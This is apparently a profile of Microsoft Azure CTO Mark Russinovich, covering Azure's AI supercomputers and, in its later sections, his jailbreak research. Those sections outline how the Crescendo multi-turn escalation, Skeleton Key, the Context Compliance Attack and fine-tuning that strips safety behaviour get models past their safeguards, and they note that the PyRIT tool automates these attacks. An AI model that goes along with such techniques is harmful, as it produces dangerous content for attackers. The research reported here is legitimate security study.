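# Mark Russinovich: Azure's AI Infrastructure and Microsoft's Jailbreak Research

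## Who is Mark Russinovich, and what is his part in Microsoft's AI work?

Mark Russinovich is a software engineer and the chief technology officer (CTO) of Microsoft Azure, the part of Microsoft that rents out computing power, storage and AI models over the internet. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, trained its best-known models on Azure's machines, and since the early 2020s Russinovich has explained in public talks how those machines work. He is also an author of research on language models, the programs behind chatbots, particularly on how ordinary users can get them to do what their makers trained them to refuse.

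Many Windows administrators know him for neither of these things.

### From Windows tools to the cloud

Russinovich earned a doctorate in computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University. In 1996 he and Bryce Cogswell founded the software company Winternals and its sister venture Sysinternals, which published tools for inspecting the inner workings of Windows. These included Process Explorer, which shows which programs are running and which files they have open, and Autoruns, which lists everything that starts up with the computer. Before joining Microsoft, he also helped expose the Sony BMG rootkit, software that the record company's CDs hid on buyers' computers, according to *About Mark*, the biography on his website.

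Microsoft bought Winternals in 2006, and Russinovich joined the company as part of the deal. He worked on Windows until 2010, then moved to Azure, which was still very small. He described the move in *Mark Russinovich Talks Jailbreaks*, a June 2024 episode of The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast. Dave Cutler, who created Windows NT and whom Russinovich calls his hero, had left the Windows group in 2006 to start a cloud platform, and four years later Russinovich decided to work on it too. He found the change natural because the same thinking about layers and interfaces applied to a data center as to a single computer. The new difficulties were keeping data consistent across many machines and "the fact that everything can fail anywhere." He expected people to forget about Sysinternals within about three years, but in 2024 he was still contributing to the tools and customers still greeted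 him as the Sysinternals guy.

The date he became CTO is less certain. *Mark Russinovich*, a profile on the site me.sh, gives September 2014, which his own biography neither confirms nor contradicts.

### His posts in late 2026

Russinovich is CTO of Azure, deputy chief information security officer (CISO) and Technical Fellow at Microsoft, according to his website. He also chairs the board of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body that works on the security of freely shared code. OpenSSF's *Balancing AI and Software Security with Mark Russinovich* (2026) introduced him in September as Azure's CTO, its deputy CISO and the foundation's chair, and OpenSSF's board page also lists him as chair.

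The CTO of a cloud business is responsible for its technical direction, including what kinds of servers it should build towards, how storage and networks should fit together, and how to keep each customer's data separate. RunAs Radio's *More Azure Innovations with Mark Russinovich* (2025) describes Russinovich's job as overseeing "the technical strategy and architecture" of Azure. His post is easily confused with that of Kevin Scott, Microsoft's company-wide CTO, who has had far more to do with OpenAI.

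Technical Fellow is one of Microsoft's highest ranks for engineers. It recognises technical standing and gives little indication of the holder's daily work or how many people he manages. Arun Kishan, for instance, is both a Technical Fellow and the corporate vice president of Azure Compute, according to his byline in *Ignite 2026* (Kishan, 2026). Other large technology companies have similar ranks. Eric Brewer, who sits on the OpenSSF board with Russinovich, is a Google Fellow, and Matt Wilson of Amazon's cloud business is a Distinguished Engineer.

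The security post is newer. Microsoft set up a Cybersecurity Governance Council in 2024 and named deputy CISOs, each responsible for an area. In a 2025 Microsoft profile of three of them, Russinovich described his area as Azure, the core operating system and the engineering systems "that the entire company depends on." The deputy for AI was Yonatan Zunger, a former Google engineer whose team tests Microsoft's generative AI products before release and handles incidents involving AI. So Russinovich's research on language models is outside his formal security job, at least as Microsoft defined it in 2025.

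### What he designs, and what others decide

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units that work at the same time. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images for video games, but they are also very good at multiplying the enormous tables of numbers that largely make up a language model. Training is the process of setting those numbers. The model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and a program adjusts the numbers to make each prediction a little better. Training a leading model takes weeks or months on thousands of GPUs, joined by a fast network into what engineers call an AI supercomputer. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. A cloud company needs GPUs for both training and inference, and has to choose who gets them.

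Russinovich works on the technical side of this. His biography lists AI infrastructure among the areas he gives direction to, along with Azure's computing, networking and storage, and in the RunAs Radio interview he talked about working with hardware manufacturers on servers that suit Azure's largest customers. Many other people are involved. Rani Borkar, whose title in Microsoft's *Rani Borkar posts* is president for Azure Hardware Systems and Infrastructure, leads the organisations that plan, develop and deploy the hardware. Microsoft has described her remit as running "from silicon, to systems, to supply chain." Kishan's group runs the computing service on top of that hardware.

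When Russinovich gives a talk such as *AI Infrastructure Innovations at Microsoft*, he is presenting a good deal of work that other people led. The talks are good evidence of what Microsoft built, but outsiders can rarely tell which parts of a given machine were his idea.

The division of responsibility is clearer for spending. Girish Bablani, the president of Azure, has about 11,500 employees in his group and told senior leaders there to look for savings, according to The Information's *Microsoft Cloud President Asks Leaders to Find 20% Cost Cuts*. CRN's *Microsoft’s Rajesh Jha To Retire, CEO Satya Nadella Promotes Seven Executives* names Scott Guthrie as executive vice president of the wider cloud group.

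The partnership with OpenAI came from higher up still. More than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, which GeekWire reviewed in January 2026, show in unusual detail how the company made these decisions. In 2017 OpenAI wanted 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia GPUs to train a system that could beat the best human players at the video game Dota 2. Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman took the request to Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. Jason Zander, an executive on the cloud side, worked out the cost and told Nadella that the figure "frankly makes it a non-starter." Microsoft declined, and OpenAI took the project to Google.

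Two years later Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI. Nadella testified that he and Scott drove that decision after concluding that OpenAI's work on large language models was more promising than the alternatives. Bill Gates had wanted Microsoft to build the technology itself. Scott had looked into how far Microsoft lagged behind Google in training models and "got very, very worried." Musk's side chose the documents as exhibits to support his case, but they include Nadella's own testimony about who made the decision.

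Russinovich can shape what a rack of GPUs looks like, but other executives decide how many racks Microsoft buys and whether OpenAI or a Copilot product gets them. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, controlled Microsoft's whole GPU budget in 2023, according to the notes to *Microsoft CTO Kevin Scott on AI copilots, disagreeing with OpenAI*, an interview on The Verge's podcast Decoder. That may have changed since. In January 2026 Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, told investors that new GPUs were split among Azure's customers, Microsoft's own Copilot assistants and internal research. If every GPU delivered in the previous two quarters had gone to Azure, she said, its growth figure would have been "over 40", according to Converge Digest's summary of the call.

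### How he came to study jailbreaks

A language model trained only to predict text will continue almost anything, whether a recipe or a scam, because its training text included both. Developers therefore add a later stage, safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Research papers usually call this alignment, a word with several other meanings. For example, if someone asks a chatbot to write an email that pretends to come from a bank in order to collect customers' passwords, a model with adequate safety training will decline and may offer to explain how to recognise such an email.

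A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to write the email anyway. The attacker can type it into the same text box everyone else uses, without access to the company's computers and often without programming skill. To find jailbreaks before strangers do, companies use red teaming, which means attacking your own system, or that of someone who has agreed to it, to find weak points.

Microsoft has had a red team for AI since 2018, but Russinovich joined its work only when the company was preparing to add a chatbot to its Bing search engine. He told the podcast that he had followed the field for years and had taken online courses in deep learning well before ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI had shared its new model, GPT-4, with Microsoft, which wanted to put it into Bing in early 2023 and had about two months to do it. The company was nervous because Twitter users had quickly got an earlier chatbot,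 Tay, to post racist abuse. The head of the AI Red Team was looking for extra people to test the new system. Russinovich, who said the work is "like puzzles," joined as what he calls a virtual member, on top of his normal job.

Jailbreaking the model was easy in those first weeks. Russinovich recalled that the team found new jailbreaks every few days and kept them in spreadsheets. The Bing team added countermeasures and passed the findings to OpenAI, which worked on the model's safety training. The model became steadily harder to break. Russinovich kept looking for jailbreaks after the launch. This work led to Crescendo, which he and Ronen Eldan of Microsoft Research discovered independently, and Skeleton Key followed in 2024.

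This is his own recollection, given on his employer's podcast, and he misdated Tay, placing it 14 or 15 years in the past when Microsoft had released it in 2016. The outline is still plausible, and it shows that the research began with a person typing at a chatbot to see what would happen, with systematic testing coming later.

It also had less to do with his earlier career than one might expect. With Sysinternals, Russinovich could watch a program open a file or start another program and work out exactly why. He couldn't trace a language model's behavior that way, and he came to think about the model as he would about a person. When the podcast's host, Sherrod DeGrippo, compared jailbreaking to social engineering, the security term for tricking people into giving something away, he agreed, saying of language models that "you can trick them in the same way that you can trick people."

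From this he drew an analogy to explain the risk to businesses, comparing a language model to a very junior employee who is sharp and eager to please but easily persuaded. Someone who sounds senior can talk such an employee into breaking company policy, and the employee may trust a document that came with a warning not to trust it. A company would not let a new hire sign off on a million-dollar purchase order, so it should not let a language model do it either. The analogy is useful as advice about how much authority to hand over, but it breaks down because junior employees become harder to fool as they gain experience. Russinovich's view in 2024 was that susceptibility to jailbreaks is inherent in the way today's models work, and that "it can't be fixed." That claim is much stronger than the analogy can support, and it needs separate evidence.

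### Microsoft's commercial interest

Russinovich explains supercomputers and also publishes ways of getting round the safety training of the models that run on them. Azure connects these two kinds of work. Microsoft earns money when customers run models on its cloud, and customers who worry about jailbreaks can also buy protection from it, including content filters, which are separate programs that screen what goes into a model and what comes out.

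Security is a large part of Microsoft's sales pitch. At Ignite, the company's big customer conference, in November 2026, Ulag invited businesses to "scale AI securely on Azure" (*Microsoft Ignite 2026*, 2026). InfoQ's *Recap of Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) reported that Microsoft had added new identity and governance controls for AI agents across Azure and its security products. Agents are programs that use a model to carry out tasks as well as answer questions.

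Microsoft spent $115.9 billion on equipment in its last fiscal year, as Arshad reported in *Microsoft's 11-developer Cowork team is CEO Satya Nadella's template for a company* (2026). According to GeekWire, OpenAI has committed to spending $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI. At the end of 2025 Microsoft had $625 billion of business under contract but not yet delivered, and OpenAI made up about 45% of it, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Q2 2026* (2026). That is roughly $280 billion from a single customer. Hood had told colleagues in 2019 that if OpenAI succeeded, the real money for Microsoft would come from Azure's revenue, not from the return on its investment.

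Russinovich therefore has a stake in his argument that safety training alone will never be enough. If he is right, every business that uses a language model needs additional protection around it, which Microsoft sells. But the jailbreaks also worked on models from OpenAI, whose success matters greatly to Microsoft, so publishing them could reflect badly on a partner. Anyone with access to a model can try a published jailbreak on it, so readers don't have to rely on Microsoft's word that the attacks work. Microsoft's statements about how well its own filters stop those attacks call for more caution, because the company is evaluating a product it sells.

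## What has he disclosed about the supercomputers built for OpenAI?

In *Inside Microsoft AI hardware innovation*, Russinovich shows a slide tracing growth from 10,000 GPUs in May 2020 to 14,400 newer ones in November 2023 and "30x supercomputers" in May 2024. An outside body measured the 2023 machine. The other two figures are Microsoft's own, and "30x" does not describe a single machine.

### From 10,000 GPUs to "30x"

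Microsoft announced the first supercomputer in May 2020. Microsoft built it with OpenAI, for OpenAI's exclusive use, and it had 10,000 GPUs and more than 285,000 CPU cores. Russinovich's slide lists the GPUs as Nvidia V100s and ranks the machine fifth in the world. That ranking is Microsoft's own comparison with the TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the fastest supercomputers. Microsoft never submitted the standard test result required to enter the list. Russinovich acknowledged this at the company's Build conference in 2024, saying that the machine would have made the top five if Microsoft had entered it.

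The slide leaves out a generation. For the next machine, Microsoft connected tens of thousands of Nvidia A100 GPUs and changed how it arranged servers on the racks to prevent power outages, according to TechCentral. Scott Guthrie would not give a price but said it was "probably larger" than several hundred million dollars. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4 on this machine. Kevin Scott said at Build 2024 that Microsoft had delivered the GPT-4 system in 2022. He indicated its size only by comparing it to an orca, the 2020 machine to a shark, and the newest to a whale.

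The November 2023 figure is much firmer. A system called Eagle, with 14,400 Nvidia H100 GPUs, scored 561.2 petaflops, or about 561 million billion calculations a second, and placed third on the TOP500 list. TOP500 called this the highest rank a cloud system had ever achieved. Eagle had slipped to seventh by November 2026, according to TOP500's *Microsoft Azure*. The test uses the high-precision arithmetic that scientific simulations need, while AI training mostly uses faster, less precise arithmetic, so the ranking is only a rough guide to how well Eagle trains models. The ranking also understates the machine, since Russinovich said in a May 2024 Microsoft Mechanics video, *What runs GPT-4o and Microsoft Copilot?*, that the 14,400 GPUs were "just a fraction of the ultimate scale of that supercomputer."

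He explained the "30x" figure in the same episode. Microsoft was by then deploying the equivalent of five Eagles every month, and six months had passed since November, which makes thirty. The figure is therefore the computing power added across Azure, measured in Eagles, and it includes equipment for running models as well as for training them. Simon Bisson, a technology journalist who reported on the Build talk, took it to mean that Microsoft had more than 30 similar supercomputers in data centers around the world. The slide's wording can be read that way, but Russinovich's explanation does not support it.

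Taken literally, thirty Eagles would be 432,000 H100s. Russinovich did not give a number of chips, and no outside ranking covers the total.

### Why one broken GPU stops the whole job

Microsoft's 2020 announcement describes two ways of dividing training work, and large runs combine them. In model parallelism, engineers split the model's layers among several machines. In data parallelism, they make several copies of the model and train each on different text.

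Each copy works through its share of the text and calculates how its numbers should change. The copies then exchange these changes over the network and average them, an operation called all-reduce. Every copy applies the same average, so they all stay identical. Training repeats this step an enormous number of times.

No GPU can move on until the average is complete, so all of them run only as fast as the slowest one. If one stops, thousands of others sit idle.

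At a hypothetical rate of one failure per GPU every 50,000 hours, or about 5.7 years of constant use, a machine with 14,400 GPUs would have a failure about every three and a half hours. If the failures were independent, its chance of running for a whole day without one would be roughly 1 in 1,000. With 100,000 GPUs, there would be a failure about every half hour. In a real machine, cables, switches and power supplies also fail.

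However, the number of failures in a run depends on the total GPU time, not on how many GPUs share the work. Bisson reported that Russinovich used Meta's Llama 3 70B as an example at Build. Training it takes 6.4 million GPU hours, which would be 730 years on one GPU or about 27 days on one of Microsoft's supercomputers. The 27-day figure implies roughly 10,000 GPUs. At the invented rate, this run would have about 128 failures. A larger machine would have about the same number in fewer days.

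### Checkpoints and Project Forge

The standard protection is a checkpoint, a saved state of the training run that includes the model's numbers and how far the training has got. After a failure, engineers replace the faulty server, load the latest checkpoint on every machine and repeat the training done since it was saved.

Saving more often reduces the work lost in a failure but increases the time the job spends paused. The table continues the example of a failure every three and a half hours and assumes that each save pauses the job for one minute. It leaves out restart time.

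| Time between checkpoints | Time lost to saving | Time lost to redoing work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10% | 2% | 12% |
| 20 minutes | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| 60 minutes | 2% | 14% | 16% |

Even the best of these settings wastes a tenth of a very expensive machine's time. Faster saving or faster recovery would reduce the waste.

Microsoft's Project Forge saves checkpoints of training jobs so that they can resume after a failure. Russinovich presented it in the May 2023 Microsoft Mechanics episode *What runs ChatGPT?*, which included a demonstration of restoring a job from its checkpoint. NVIDIA's *New Video*, a summary of the episode, describes server failures and brief network dropouts as inevitable in large-scale training and calls Forge's checkpointing "transparent". In computing, that usually means the surrounding system does the saving, so developers don't have to build it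 into the training program.

Because Forge can save and restore a job, it can also move it. By 2024 Russinovich was presenting Forge as the scheduler for Azure's AI hardware, which it treats as a single supply that Microsoft calls One Pool. Each job has a priority. When an urgent job needs GPUs, Forge can evict a less urgent one and continue it on a different type of chip or in another part of the world, according to Bisson. It also detects failures, restarts jobs and repairs the machines they run on. Keeping GPUs busy matters commercially because an idle one costs Microsoft nearly as much as a busy one. A demonstration can show that the method works, but outsiders can't tell from it how much time the machines for OpenAI lose.

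### The network and the Maia chip

All-reduce sends huge amounts of data between GPUs at every step, so the network can slow training as easily as the chips can. In 2020 each GPU server had a 400-gigabit-per-second connection. By 2024, according to Bisson's report, each GPU had its own 400-gigabit-per-second connection for communicating with GPUs in other servers, and the eight GPUs inside a server could exchange data much faster.

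Microsoft connects the servers with InfiniBand, a type of network designed for supercomputers. Russinovich said the size of the InfiniBand network was "really, the only difference" between OpenAI's machines and those other customers can rent. OpenAI's network covers an entire supercomputer, with tens of thousands of servers. He said the usual network for other customers covers 1,000 to 2,000 servers, though he may have meant GPUs, since connecting that many servers requires an extra layer of switches that inference has little use for. Microsoft's technicians use 3D-printed sleds to pull bundles of cables along the shelves above the racks.

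Maia, Microsoft's own AI chip, instead uses Ethernet, the same family of technology that connects office computers. According to Russinovich's slides, Microsoft chose Ethernet because many companies make equipment for it, competition keeps the price down, and it works at the scale of a whole data center.

The first version, Maia 100, was for Microsoft's internal use. It had 64 gigabytes of fast memory, compared with 192 for AMD's MI300X, which Azure was already renting out. Memory matters for inference because the whole model has to fit in it. Russinovich's rule of thumb is two bytes per parameter, so a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, needs 350 gigabytes. Working data can add more than 40%, for a total of about 490 gigabytes. By memory alone, that model would need eight Maia 100s or three MI300Xs.

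In 2024 Russinovich showed the model behind GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, running on Maia, and said there was no noticeable loss of speed or accuracy. He also promoted Triton, a programming layer developed with OpenAI that is meant to let the same code run on Nvidia, AMD and Maia chips. A year later, he said on Microsoft Mechanics that Maia was running some of the company's Copilot services. Microsoft's newest version, Maia 300, arrived in November 2026. The company expects it to produce 40% more tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write) per watt than leading GPU systems, according to Kishan.

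### Cooling and power

An H100 draws 700 watts, nearly all of which ends up as heat. Fans can remove that heat, but they use a lot of electricity. Maia was Microsoft's first liquid-cooled system for AI. Liquid circulates in a closed loop between the chips and heat exchangers in a second cabinet beside the rack. Microsoft calls the cabinet a sidekick. By 2025 Russinovich was describing liquid cooling as part of Azure's AI infrastructure generally.

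His slides also show a more experimental cooling method, microfluidics. In ordinary liquid cooling, a metal plate on top of the chip carries the heat away. Microfluidics brings the liquid into the chip package, where it flows between pins about a fifth of a millimetre high. Russinovich (2025) said at the Ignite conference, in *Inside Azure Innovations with Mark Russinovich*, that Microsoft was by then using machine learning to lay out the channels so that more coolant reached the parts of a chip that usually get hottest.

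Microsoft also tries to fit more servers into the power it already has. Data centers normally set aside enough electricity for every server to run at full power at once. According to Russinovich's slides, training comes close to using all of it, leaving only 3% spare, while inference is less steady and leaves 21%. Project POLCA therefore installs more inference servers than the power supply could support at full load, and slows some of them down if demand gets too close to the limit. Microsoft says this allows 30% more servers with minimal loss of performance. That is roughly consistent with the slides, since 21% spare power would make room for about 27% more servers before any had to slow down.

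### Sharing one model among many customers

Customers often want a model fine-tuned, meaning adapted to their own work. A separate copy for each customer would be very expensive when a model takes up hundreds of gigabytes.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, needs far fewer resources. It leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of corrections to add to the model's calculations. Each correction is the product of two narrow tables of numbers. A 10,000-by-10,000 table has 100 million numbers, but two 10,000-by-8 tables have only 160,000 in total. Russinovich gave the example of adding 100 megabytes to a base model of several hundred gigabytes.

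Multi-LoRA lets many customers use the same base model at once. The servers do the main calculation for each request with the shared model, then add that customer's corrections. Russinovich said Azure could attach hundreds or thousands of these sets of corrections and keep them isolated from one another. A thousand full copies of a 350-gigabyte model would need 350 terabytes of memory, while one copy with a thousand sets of corrections would need about 450 gigabytes.

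Savings like these matter because Russinovich saw demand growing fastest in inference. He said Azure processed over 100 trillion tokens in the first quarter of 2025, five times as many as a year earlier. He also demonstrated a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 GPUs producing 865,000 tokens a second, and estimated that it could serve 3.7 million people a day. That estimate is generous because it assumes that requests arrive evenly around the clock, and because the test used Llama 2 70B, an already old model much smaller than DeepSeek R1, another model in the same presentation.

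### Training across several data centers

In October 2024 Russinovich called it "inevitable" that training would spread across several data centers, perhaps even across regions. The most advanced models then had to train inside a single building, Albergotti (2024) reported in Semafor, but a data center would soon need several gigawatts, as much as hundreds of thousands of homes, and the American grid would struggle to deliver that much power to one place. Russinovich expected the sites would probably have to be near each other. He wasn't sure when the shift would happen, but said, "I don't think we're too far away."

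Microsoft did move in the direction he predicted. In 2025 it announced Fairwater, a very large AI data center in Wisconsin, and said it was building identical ones elsewhere in the United States (Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter*). At Ignite that November, 13 months after the Semafor interview, it presented a second Fairwater site in Atlanta, connected to the one in Wisconsin and to older GPU clusters. Converge Digest reported that the design could join hundreds of thousands of GPUs into one supercomputer.

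He seems to have been too cautious about distance. Atlanta and the Wisconsin site are roughly 1,000 kilometres apart, and light takes about five milliseconds to travel that far in a glass fibre. GPUs normally wait only microseconds for each other, so a training run across both locations has to limit how often the sites exchange data. The connection makes such a run possible, but it doesn't prove that anyone has trained a leading model that way.

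Power has been as much of a constraint as he expected. When Microsoft announced Fairwater, it also announced plans to build the UK's largest supercomputer with the company Nscale at Loughton, near London. Microsoft pulled out in October 2026 after Nscale could not secure electricity for the site before 2030.

Microsoft has also continued to build elsewhere. Azure had more than 500 data centers in 80 regions by Build 2026, according to TechRadar's *'A new approach'* (2026). Nvidia's next generation of racks, Vera Rubin NVL72, was running in Azure data centers in November 2026, according to Nvidia's announcement, *NVIDIA and Microsoft Expand Accelerated Computing From Azure to Windows PCs* (Salvator, 2026).

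### Microsoft and OpenAI in late 2026

Microsoft built the 2020 supercomputer for a single customer, OpenAI, as part of a close partnership. The two companies are now less exclusive but do far more business. OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue, about 11% of the total, in the quarter ending September 30, 2026. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, took the figure from Microsoft's quarterly filing and noted that it was more than Microsoft made from Xbox or from search and advertising.

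OpenAI's $250 billion commitment to Azure still stands, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026). At $10 billion a quarter, the commitment would last a little over six years, or longer if some of that money is for something other than Azure. 24matins notes that the breakdown of the $10 billion is unclear.

Sweezy (2026) reported in June, in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, that Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their terms in 2026 and that Microsoft can now develop leading models that compete directly with OpenAI's. Microsoft's own models therefore increasingly compete with OpenAI's for Azure's GPUs.

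### A former engineer's criticism

Axel Rietschin, who rejoined Microsoft in May 2023 to work on Azure's core software, gives a much less flattering account than the conference talks. In *How Microsoft Vaporized a Trillion Dollars* (March 2026), he writes that Microsoft "all but lost OpenAI", its largest customer, because of poor engineering decisions.

Rietschin's main example is Azure Boost, a card that takes over networking and storage work from a server's main processor. He says that on his first morning, managers were discussing how to move large parts of Windows onto the card's tiny, low-power chip, which runs Linux. He thought this was impossible. He later learned that the company had identified 173 agents (background programs that manage a server, not AI agents) as candidates for the move, and he found nobody who could explain why Azure needed them all. He also says the existing software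 struggled with a few dozen virtual machines per server, although the layer beneath it could handle 1,024. A virtual machine is a share of a server that behaves like a separate computer. Rietschin wrote to Microsoft's chief executive, its board and the head of its cloud business, and describes their response as "total silence."

This account comes from one former employee, who attended the meeting and had the background to judge the plan. His claim about OpenAI is harder to accept as written, because OpenAI was paying Microsoft $10 billion a quarter six months later. The partnership did become less exclusive, but a shortage of computing power or OpenAI's wish for more than one supplier could also explain that.

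At Ignite 2025, Russinovich said that more than a quarter of Microsoft's servers had the Azure Boost card and that all new ones would. This doesn't refute Rietschin, who objected to the plan for moving the management software. But his criticism applies mainly to servers that Azure divides into virtual machines. In the same talk, Russinovich said that Microsoft had originally developed its "bare-metal" servers, which give a customer the hardware without a virtualization layer, for OpenAI's training work.

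## What did the jailbreak research find, and does it still hold?

GPT-4, which OpenAI probably trained on Azure's second supercomputer, was also a main target of Russinovich's best-known research. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan introduced a jailbreak called Crescendo in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024). They released the paper in April 2024 and presented it at USENIX Security, an academic conference, in August 2025 (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2025).

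Crescendo is a multi-turn jailbreak, meaning it is spread over several messages instead of one prompt. The user starts with a harmless question on a related subject, then asks for slightly more in each message, building on what the model has just written. No single message has to look dangerous, which was a problem for safety training and filters that mostly targeted harmful requests in individual messages.

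The authors first tested Crescendo by hand on seven models, including those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They used ten tasks, from a rant full of swearing to a drug recipe, and made up to four attempts at each. Crescendo worked in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task. In two of those, both on Gemini, the model wrote the forbidden text but a content filter blocked it.

They also tested whether the gradual approach was responsible for the jailbreak's success. In a three-message conversation meant to get Llama 2 to swear, the last request had a 99.9% chance of success. Without the opening message, the chance was 17.3%, and when the last request named the swear word outright, it was below 1%. These differences are very large, but the authors estimated the chances from how likely the reply was to begin with "Sure", and they tested only one mild task on one model.

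### The automated test

To measure success rates, the authors built a tool that used GPT-4 to conduct the conversation. GPT-4 wrote each message after seeing the target's last reply, for up to ten rounds, and could withdraw and reword up to ten messages that the target refused. The authors ran the tool ten times on each of 50 harmful tasks from AdvBench, a standard collection, and compared it with four existing methods.

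An attack success rate can mean the share of attempts that work or the share of tasks on which at least one attempt works. The table gives both.

| Method | GPT-4: attempts | GPT-4: tasks | Gemini Pro: attempts | Gemini Pro: tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56.2% | 98% | 82.6% | 100% |
| PAIR | 40.0% | 76% | 33.0% | 80% |
| Many-Shot Jailbreak | 37.0% | 86% | 35.4% | 88% |
| Contextual Interaction Attack | 35.6% | 82% | 42.4% | 92% |
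| Chain of Attack | 22.0% | 22% | 24.0% | 24% |

On GPT-4, Crescendo failed on a single task, as did every other method. Most successful conversations needed fewer than five messages.

The abstract understates the GPT-4 result by describing it as "29-61% higher performance" than the other methods. PAIR, the best of those methods, succeeded in 40.0% of attempts, 16.2 percentage points below Crescendo. That gap is 29% of Crescendo's own rate but about 40% of PAIR's, and the second figure is what "higher" normally means. The 61% figure has the same problem, since Crescendo's rate was 155% higher than Chain of Attack's.

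The comparison was not perfectly even, though. Many-Shot Jailbreak had no published code, so the authors rebuilt it. They gave it 100 examples instead of the recommended 128 to stay within GPT-4's limits. They ran Chain of Attack with its default settings instead of ten separate times, which probably explains why its two figures are identical.

### GPT-4 as attacker, target and judge

GPT-4 also judged whether each attack had worked. This saved people from reading thousands of unpleasant replies, but it made the results depend on a model with its own safety training. GPT-4 sometimes wrote that a reply completed the task but didn't mark it as a success because the content broke safety rules. The researchers added a second GPT-4 judge to catch these contradictions and read the highest-scoring replies themselves. They also ran replies through two commercial filters, one of them Microsoft's,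 neither of which covers misinformation.

Newer work suggests that this approach was reasonable but somewhat inflated the success rates. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested five multi-turn attacks and then counted only the successes on which three different automated judges agreed. Crescendo's success rate against GPT-4o fell from 74.2% of tasks to 64.8%, while that of another attack, Foot-in-the-Door, fell from 86.8% to 17.6%. Crescendo's figures therefore hold up much better than some competitors'. Even so, a judge that checks whether a reply does what the task asked can't establish whether a recipe in it would work.

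Using a model as the attacker can push the results in the other direction, because the attacker may refuse to attack. Russinovich and his co-authors noticed this with GPT-4. *ADVERSA* (2026), a very small test with five conversations per target, lost three of ten possible attack messages against Gemini 3.1 Pro to such refusals, which made Gemini look more resistant than it was.

### Two defences that helped a little

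The Crescendo paper tested two defences, Self-Reminder and Goal Prioritization. Both wrap every user message in extra text that reminds the model to behave responsibly. With GPT-4 as the target, they reduced the attack's success on the harder tasks, such as a recipe for a toxin, but made little difference to political misinformation or a violent story. The attack regained some of its lost success when the attacker was allowed more rounds and more rewording.

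This was a fairly easy test for the attack, since a reminder attached to a harmless-looking message gives the model little to refuse. In *Crescendo*, Russinovich and Salem (2025) wrote that they knew of no defence against multi-turn attacks except output filters. The original paper suggested that designers assume models will eventually be jailbroken.

### What happens inside the model

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which later layers use to produce the output. These internal representations can show whether the model is treating a text as harmful. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) used them to study why Crescendo works. Yonatan Zunger, Microsoft's deputy CISO for AI, was a co-author.

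The researchers used two versions of Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. One had ordinary safety training, and the other also had "circuit breakers", extra training that disrupts the model's output when its internal representations look harmful. The researchers trained a classifier to tell harmful from harmless single-message exchanges using only those representations, and it was more than 99% accurate on new examples.

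Then they applied the classifier to the final, harmful replies from five successful Crescendo conversations, keeping each reply the same but changing how much of the earlier conversation the model saw before it. When the model saw more of the conversation, the classifier generally marked less of the reply as harmful. By the end, the model was representing text as mostly harmless even though it would normally refuse to write it.

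This would explain why circuit breakers did so poorly. In automated tests, 54.2% of Crescendo attempts against the hardened model succeeded, compared with the 3.8% average that the developers of circuit breakers had reported for single-message attacks. Microsoft's researchers found that their automated judge's verdicts did not always match their definition of success, so the 54.2% is approximate, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

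A result from the 2025 study complicates the 2024 paper's suggestion that models pay particular attention to text they wrote themselves. Presenting a conversation as one long message from the user produced nearly the same representations as the original conversation did, so the content of the earlier text seems to matter much more than who wrote it. Five conversations with one small model can't settle this, and Bullwinkel and colleagues offer their account only as a possible explanation.

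### Skeleton Key and later attacks

Russinovich presented another jailbreak at Build in May 2024 under the name Master Key, and Microsoft published the details in June as Skeleton Key. The user persuades the model to put a warning on harmful answers instead of refusing to give them. Once this works, the user can ask about forbidden subjects directly, whereas with Crescendo the user has to work towards each one separately.

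Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* lists seven affected models: Llama 3 70B, Gemini Pro, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude 3 Opus and Cohere's Command R+. Microsoft tested them in April and May 2024 on subjects including explosives, bioweapons and self-harm, and says all seven complied fully. The post doesn't give success rates or the number of attempts, so readers can't compare Skeleton Key with Crescendo or tell whether it worked every time.

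GPT-4 largely resisted the attack, which worked on it only through the system message. Developers use this message to give a model standing instructions, and users of most apps can't edit it. Microsoft concluded that GPT-4's separation of developers' instructions from users' messages was effective. But the attack also worked on the newer GPT-4o, so the protection had not carried over reliably between models.

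Microsoft updated its Copilot assistants and said that Prompt Shields, a filter it offers to Azure customers, could detect and block Skeleton Key. It published no figures for how often the filter succeeds.

Russinovich has since looked at weaknesses outside the conversation. *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think*, a March 2025 Microsoft post under his name, describes the Context Compliance Attack, which relies on a falsified record of the conversation. It therefore fails against services that keep the record on their own servers, such as ChatGPT and Copilot. *GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich, Cai and colleagues, February 2026) showed that a little further training can remove the safety behavior from 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, while leaving them nearly as capable as before.

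### Should Microsoft have released the tools?

Microsoft's free, publicly available red-teaming toolkit, PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Tool), includes automated versions of Crescendo, Skeleton Key and the Context Compliance Attack.

One objection is that Crescendo takes patience and some imagination by hand, while a person with the tool needs only a task and access to a model, and can leave it running. Developers also can't fix a language model with a small patch to the faulty code, as Microsoft does with Windows. They have to retrain the model or add protection around it, and nobody can recall an open-weight model from people who have already downloaded it.

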